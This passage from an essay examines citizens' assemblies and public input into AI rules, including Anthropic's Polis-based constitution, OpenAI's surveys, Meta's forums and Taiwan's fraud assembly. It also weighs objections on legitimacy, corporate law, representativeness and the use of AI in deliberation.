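About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the country, used a website called Polis to vote on what rules an AI system should follow. Polis users vote on short statements and can add their own, but they cannot reply to one another. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two, which disagreed on some statements but agreed on most.

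Anthropic's researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, merged similar ideas, and kept the statements that had broad support in both groups. They reworded these as instructions for comparing two answers, in the form "choose the response that is more...". This produced a "public constitution" to compare with the one Anthropic's staff had written. About half of the ideas in the two overlapped. Compared with Anthropic's version, the public's put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

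The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. During training, each model criticised and rewrote its own answers to follow the principles, then learned from an AI's judgements of which of two answers fitted them better. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype.

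Participants in the exercise supplied sentences and voted on them, and Anthropic's staff assembled the constitution. Tech Policy Press overstated the participants' role when it described the exercise as gathering 1,000 people to draft a constitution. The exercise also lacked most of what Ovadya means by deliberation. Participants didn't hear from experts or have to answer objections, so their votes recorded what they already thought.

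The model trained on the public constitution was for research only, but Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the constitution's clauses to help train Claude 3, released in March 2024. The clause asks Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic reported that it reduced stereotyping in the model's answers. This is the clearest case so far of a sentence from the public being used in a widely used AI system, though Anthropic chose the sentence.

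Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at L1 on their scale, and only "arguably", because the public informed the company and the company decided. They add that Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same participants and website if it had settled in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. With a promise to adopt the result, the exercise would have been at L3. When Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026, its staff wrote the new text with comments from outside experts and did not repeat the public vote.

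### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI at first paid other people to experiment. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for "democratic inputs to AI", the programme Ovadya was advising. It said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. The winning teams built tools for finding agreement, such as software that drafts a policy from a large online discussion and then tests it on the participants. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that some teams had seen people's views change from one day to the next. This is a problem for a company that wants stable rules, and a reason to hold regular assemblies, as Ovadya proposes, rather than a single consultation.

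The Collective Intelligence Project had meanwhile worked with OpenAI on an alignment assembly in which about 1,000 Americans ranked their concerns about AI. A main concern was that society might come to rely too heavily on systems it did not understand. OpenAI learned what worried the participants, but it did not get a rule it could adopt or reject.

OpenAI's collective alignment team, set up after the grants, came closer to that in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec, OpenAI's version of an AI constitution. The rankings mostly matched, and where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and left others alone.

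These changes went into the rules for OpenAI's actual products, so the survey arguably had a wider effect than Anthropic's single clause. But participants answered individually, without the hearings and discussion of an assembly, and OpenAI's staff decided which disagreements to act on and wrote the new wording. The survey would also be L1 on Ovadya's scale.

Taiwan's government ran the only alignment assembly that had legal consequences for platforms. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to randomly selected people, inviting them to discuss online fraud and manipulation, and about 450 took part in the deliberation. They favoured making platforms verify who is behind an advertisement, and in July parliament passed a law that requires this. Facebook must comply with the law in Taiwan even if it disagrees with the assembly's conclusions.

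### What the companies were doing in 2026

Meta has kept holding forums. In October 2024 it consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured agents that remember earlier conversations and adapt to the local culture, provided users stay in control. In November 2025 it asked 550 people in India and the United States about wearable devices. Meta said one of the guiding questions was who should decide the rules for the technology, which is close to the question Ovadya started from.

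The Stanford lab's April 2025 announcement, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, said that Meta would publish more about how it used the findings, and that the lab would call participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what had come of their work. A month later, Meta's *Governance Innovation* claimed that the forums "place more control in the hands of users". Yet Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, names no product or policy that changed as a result. It presents the findings as support for personalised AI, which Meta was already building.

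Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in a November 2025 forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes as "industry-wide". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not take part. The 503 participants, again from India and the United States, were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but less so if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the exercise a blueprint for further collaboration, but does not commit the company to requiring such approval. Stanford planned another forum for later in 2026, with more companies.

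A shared forum costs each company less and makes it harder for any one of them to shape the questions to suit its own product. But the companies can more easily ignore the participants' advice, because it goes to a whole industry and no single company is responsible for replying.

The Collective Intelligence Project has moved towards testing AI systems. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, reports that more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in its Global Dialogues, and that partners including Meta and Cohere used the findings to check their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. According to the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, one of these dialogues covered the same subject as the industry-wide forum. The project is also working with Anthropic and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays workers to produce language data, to test how well AI systems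 give legal and farming advice in India. Farmers can help establish whether a model's advice is good, but Anthropic still decides what to do about bad advice.

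## Can such assemblies be legitimate, and can they work worldwide?

If a company bound itself to an assembly's decisions, perhaps a hundred people would set rules for millions of others who had not elected them and could not vote them out. Ovadya expects the assembly's decisions to carry a "people's mandate". Political theorists were debating whether such decisions do so long before technology companies took an interest in assemblies, because governments that use them face the same problem.

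### Why should outsiders accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), argues that people outside an assembly have no good reason to defer to it. Supporters usually say both that members resemble the public and that they have thought harder about the question than the public has. Lafont thinks the second claim undermines the first, because members resemble the public when they arrive but change their minds as they study the question.

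Suppose an assembly votes 75 to 25 to stop chatbots from recommending political candidates. A user who disagrees cannot tell whether she would have voted with the 75 or the 25 after the same weeks of study. If the company enforces the ban, she has to go along with people she never authorised, for reasons she has not weighed, which Lafont calls "blind deference".

Ovadya's best answer, in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, is "parascaling". The organisers use mass media to show the public how members learned about the issue and changed their minds, and pass the public's comments back to the members. Our user could then see someone like herself start out opposing the ban and come to support it. This would help if she watched, but most people have as little reason to follow an assembly's hearings as to study a referendum question.

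Another reply is that users already defer to executives, who resemble them less and rarely explain themselves. That is a good reason to prefer an assembly to a chief executive, but it does not make the assembly's verdict the public's. Lafont would still hold assemblies, but to inform and prompt wider public debate, as Ireland's did before its referendum on abortion. By her reasoning, a company should publish an assembly's proposals and let people debate them before it acts, which rules out the automatic, binding decisions near the top of Ovadya's scale.

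### Does AI need this kind of democracy?

Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, objects in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not need the democratic authorisation that a state's power needs, and that existing institutions already govern it. He also argues that participation takes so much time and money that it creates injustices of its own, and that participants can overlook moral problems.

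The objection about the burden of participation is weaker against lotteries than against mass participation, since an assembly asks a lot of a few paid people and nothing of anyone else. Himmelreich seems right that many product decisions don't need democratic authorisation. A company that makes its chatbot more formal, for example, is not ruling anybody. But Ovadya and his co-authors base their moral case for assemblies mainly on decisions that affect people who cannot opt out. The worry about moral oversights applies to any majority. A remit can forbid an assembly to discriminate against a minority, but then the protection comes from whoever writes the remit rather than from the assembly.

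One objection is that if existing institutions already govern AI, elected governments should presumably make the difficult decisions. Ovadya replied in the Belfer Center paper that a law written for all platforms may suit some of them badly, and that politicians are not impartial about rules that could affect their own re-election. Ovadya and colleagues add that AI companies know more about their systems and can act sooner than legislators, and that both the companies and the risks cross borders. They also see companies as a place to test methods that governments could adopt once the methods have matured.

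Recent events in the United States lend these replies some support. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against AI companies if they tried to slow development, then had their leaders sign a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are meanwhile setting up, and will fund, a body to coordinate safety testing. They modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but without the federal agency that oversees that regulator. Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

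The existing institutions Himmelreich points to are doing little to govern technology companies. But an assembly convened by one company would be a poor substitute, because it could bind only that company. Taiwan's government put an idea from its own assembly into a law that covers every large platform, including those that would never have convened an assembly.

### Who controls a company's assembly?

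A company that commissions an assembly may choose the question, pay the organiser and ignore the answer. Ovadya's main safeguard is "democracy-as-a-service", in which specialist organisations run assemblies for clients at arm's length. Paying a fixed sum in advance protects the organiser during one assembly, but an organiser who hopes for another contract still has a reason not to embarrass the client. Several companies could reduce this pressure by contributing to a fund whose trustees pick the organisers.

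The company's choice of question is harder to deal with. Meta's forum on chatbots, for example, never discussed the use of conversations to sell advertising, and leaving out that more lucrative question did not require rigging the discussion. Critics use the term "democracy-washing" for exercises that make a company look democratic without reducing its power. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, take the term from Himmelreich and note that some would apply it to dismiss research funded by technology companies, though they themselves judge the projects on their merits.

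A related complaint is that companies favour a kind of democracy that demands little of them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, AI laboratories have funded research that defines democracy in terms of random selection and deliberation. That definition excludes trade unions, campaign groups and political parties, which, unlike an assembly, can keep up the pressure after a company has said no. Ovadya would invite such groups to give evidence, but their influence on a company comes largely from strikes, boycotts and votes.

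### What could legally bind the company?

A promise to obey an assembly also has to fit with the duties that directors owe to the company and its shareholders. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess directors who acted in good faith and informed themselves properly. A board could therefore follow an assembly's advice on political advertising and defend this as good for the company's reputation. A permanent promise to obey every future assembly is riskier, because courts have been wary of boards that give up their own judgement.

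The company could instead write the assembly's powers into its charter, its founding legal document. Delaware allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, and the board could not take them back without a shareholder vote. But whoever receives those powers may also take on the board's duty to put the company's interests first, and assembly members bound by that duty could not properly represent the public. A charter also would not restrain a company with a dominant shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could have such a clause repealed, much as Facebook repealed its voting rule.

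A contract with an outside body, such as a charitable trust, would at least give that body the right to sue if the company ignored an assembly's decision. But a court might well award the trust money and leave the product on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. This makes it easier for directors to justify accepting a decision that costs the company money, but it does not oblige them to accept it, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty.

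Ovadya and colleagues answer the view that companies should serve only their shareholders by pointing out that profit leads to public benefit only if companies pay for the harm they cause others, which usually takes government action. This is a fair reply to the moral argument, but it also suggests that the surest way to bind a company is a law requiring it to obey the assembly. Ovadya would need legislators to pass that law, and he turned to companies because legislators are slow and partisan.

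According to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democratic institutions, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed adding a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the appointed members with one. Such an assembly would not depend on the board's promises, though the board would first have to agree to the change.

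### An assembly independent of companies and governments

Landemore has since called for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. She made the proposal with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). They wrote in September, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that AI development should slow down and promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems.

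Landemore and Tang think the laboratories are in what game theorists call a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. In an invented example with two laboratories, each gains 4 if both slow down. A laboratory that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down while its rival races gains nothing. Slowing down is the better choice only for a laboratory that is more than 75 per cent sure its rival will do the same. A laboratory with that assurance would not have to be forced to slow down.

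On this account, assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators could do the verification, but the laboratories hire them and set the risk thresholds, so their word would not reassure a rival company, let alone the Chinese government. An assembly with no stake in who wins might be a better witness.

The argument depends on the players preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If racing ahead of a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, each laboratory would race even if it knew the other would slow down, and no witness could help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Trump's threats against companies that slow down suggest that at least one of the two most important governments disagrees.

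If a company such as OpenAI commissions an assembly, as Ovadya proposes, it can carry out the decisions the next day, but it may also have shaped the question. An independent assembly can choose its own question, but no company or government has to follow its decisions, and someone would still have to fund it. In her earlier essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore conceded that a constitution for AI written by the world's public would bind states and companies only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but violating it would damage their reputations. She also thought that only public authorities could give assemblies official standing and public funding, and that the United Nations should convene the final, global assembly.

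### Who accepts the invitation?

An assembly's claim to speak for the public depends on who takes part, whoever convenes it. Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto, who have both studied and organised such exercises, report in DemocracySpot's *New publication* that the share of people invited to a citizens' assembly who agree to enter the lottery is often quite low, sometimes below 10 per cent. The share was higher for Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit, a subject on which almost everyone had an opinion. Of the 5,000 people contacted, 1,155 (23 per cent) agreed.

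People who accept an invitation to an assembly may differ from those who decline. Suppose half the population likes AI and half distrusts it, and that 30 per cent of the first group accept but only 10 per cent of the second. Three-quarters of the pool will then like AI. If the gap is the same across ages and sexes, matching members to the census on age and sex won't correct it. Organisers can correct for attitudes they ask about, as those of the Brexit assembly did by matching members to the referendum vote, but not for other attitudes.

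Small assemblies also cannot match the population on many traits at once. Spada and Peixoto give the example of four traits, such as age and income, each divided into five equal groups, plus gender divided into two. Including one person of every combination would take 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 people, while most of the assemblies they know of have around 70 members or fewer. They would keep the lottery but make more modest claims for it. They recommend that organisers hold several assemblies, including some for groups that a general one misses, and defend the method as a way to include more people and stop organised minorities from dominating.

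A worldwide lottery makes all this harder. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Ovadya notes in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* that Chinese citizens took part in a pilot global assembly on climate, and thinks China might accept others if it controlled how the results were broadcast at home. But he hopes public broadcasts will win over people outside the assembly, so if China controlled them, his answer to Lafont would fail for about a sixth of humanity.

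### Numbers against depth

Even if everyone accepted the invitation, chance would affect the result. If an assembly of 100 people, chosen by simple random sampling, votes 70 per cent in favour of a proposal, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. After the same deliberation, the whole population might have been between about 61 and 79 per cent in favour. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 points.

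Chance in the draw can change the outcome in Ovadya's example of a company that must adopt any proposal with more than 70 per cent support. An assembly of 100 would pass a proposal about one time in eight if 65 per cent of the population would back it after deliberating, and reject it about one time in seven if 75 per cent would. In an assembly of 1,000, either mistake would happen less than once in a thousand times. Spada and Peixoto warn against treating an assembly as a survey, because members influence one another. These figures therefore cover only the uncertainty from the draw, and a larger draw does not correct for who declined the invitation.

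Adding members also leaves less time for each, unless the budget grows. Ovadya says good deliberation takes at least forty hours per person. The table shows three ways to divide 40,000 hours of participants' time.

| Members | Hours each | Margin of error on a 70% vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3 points |
| 6,000 | under 7 | 1 point |

Nobody would ask members for 400 hours, so in practice an assembly of 100 would cost less but wouldn't deliberate for longer. That leaves the other two rows. Going from 1,000 people to 6,000 improves precision by about two points but cuts each member's time by five-sixths, which isn't worth it for a question that takes a weekend just to understand. Meta's forum on the metaverse was about as large as the assembly in the bottom row. Snohomish County in Washington State used a smaller group for longer when it asked how its government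 should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents met over three weekends, spent more than 1,000 hours between them, or over 25 hours each, and approved 35 recommendations.

In *Democracy as Approximation*, Ovadya (2024) treats attention as the scarce resource in any democracy. A referendum needs a little attention from everyone, while an assembly needs much more from a small group. He points out that a thousand people cannot all have a meaningful conversation with one another, and concludes that neither assemblies nor AI can fully overcome the limits of time.

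### What AI can take over

AI can still save some of that time. In 2023 Ovadya expected it to interpret between languages, explain cultural differences, do some of the facilitators' work and summarise what experts and members said. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on online fraud is the best test so far. Tang recalls that the members met online in 45 rooms of ten, and that language models then combined the rooms' ideas, which would have taken human facilitators a week. Tang says the AI only facilitated, and that members had to convince the nine others in their room before an idea went further. This is the organiser's own account, but parliament did legislate on the result.

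There is also experimental evidence for AI mediators. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) cite a large British study in which people preferred group statements written by an AI system, the Habermas Machine, to those written by human mediators. But they observe that such a system saves time for the mediator and not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

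Low and colleagues therefore tried having AI agents deliberate in people's place. Each agent interviewed its user, stored what it learned, and joined debates on its own. Opinions that agents wrote alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 means practically identical). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The size of the gap in similarity is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, an assembly of such agents might largely repeat what the underlying models tend to say.

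AI summaries could distort people's views in the same direction. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. If one of these models summarised a debate between Nigerians and Swedes, the summary might represent the Nigerians' views less fully.

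The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more hopeful, and suggests that AI synthesis can fix the poor representativeness of assemblies with only tens or hundreds of members. But processing 100,000 comments with software does not make the commenters representative of the population, and they will not have deliberated either.

Lazar and Manuali object on principle to using language models in formal democratic decisions. They distinguish four jobs that researchers have given the models: summarising opinions, combining them into a collective position, standing in for individuals, and facilitating discussion. They argue that some parts of democracy have value apart from the results they produce, and that automating those parts destroys that value. They add that people who have unequal power and disagree deeply need a fair decision procedure that they can inspect. When a model merges a thousand comments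 into five options, it settles much of the decision in a way the losing side cannot check. Lazar and Manuali would instead use language models to help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

Taken strictly, this would rule out AI summaries in any assembly whose vote binds a company. A less strict rule seems to meet most of the objection. AI could translate and manage the discussion, but members would write the final proposals themselves, and anyone could check a summary against the original comments. Translations also need checking, since a member who speaks only Hindi cannot notice that the English version left out a reservation. This checking would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

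### Can an assembly keep up with AI?

Ovadya estimated that a platform assembly could finish in under three months, which would have been too slow in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of development. An assembly convened that day would have reported in December, but the companies had signed their agreement at the White House by the end of September and were building their own safety body by mid-October.

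Ovadya suggests holding regular assemblies every quarter or even every month, which would shorten the wait. A question that came up at a random moment would wait six weeks on average for the next quarterly assembly to start, or about two weeks for a monthly one. The members would still need their forty hours, and the company would still have to handle emergencies itself.

Assemblies can also decide a question before it becomes urgent. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends them for judging what society values and how much risk it will bear, and describes their slowness as an asset in that work. An assembly could decide in January how much risk of a serious cyberattack is acceptable, and a company's testers could apply that decision to a model finished in June. If the model could do something nobody had foreseen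 in January, the assembly's decision might not cover it.

Ovadya and colleagues allow decisions to expire, which would at least keep an outdated rule from binding a company forever. But if a limit on a model's autonomy lapses when the model passes a certain benchmark, the company is freed from the limit just as the model becomes more dangerous. It would be safer if passing the benchmark triggered a new assembly and the old limit stayed in force until that assembly had voted.

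Landemore would start faster and correct the result later. AI companies would first use their chatbots, which together reach well over a billion people, to ask the public what AI should and should never do. They would produce a draft constitution within months. People would then revise the draft by deliberating with one another online, and national assemblies and a global one could eventually replace it. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since it would come from the users of a few products through models those companies control. If nobody sponsored the later stages, that draft would be the only one.
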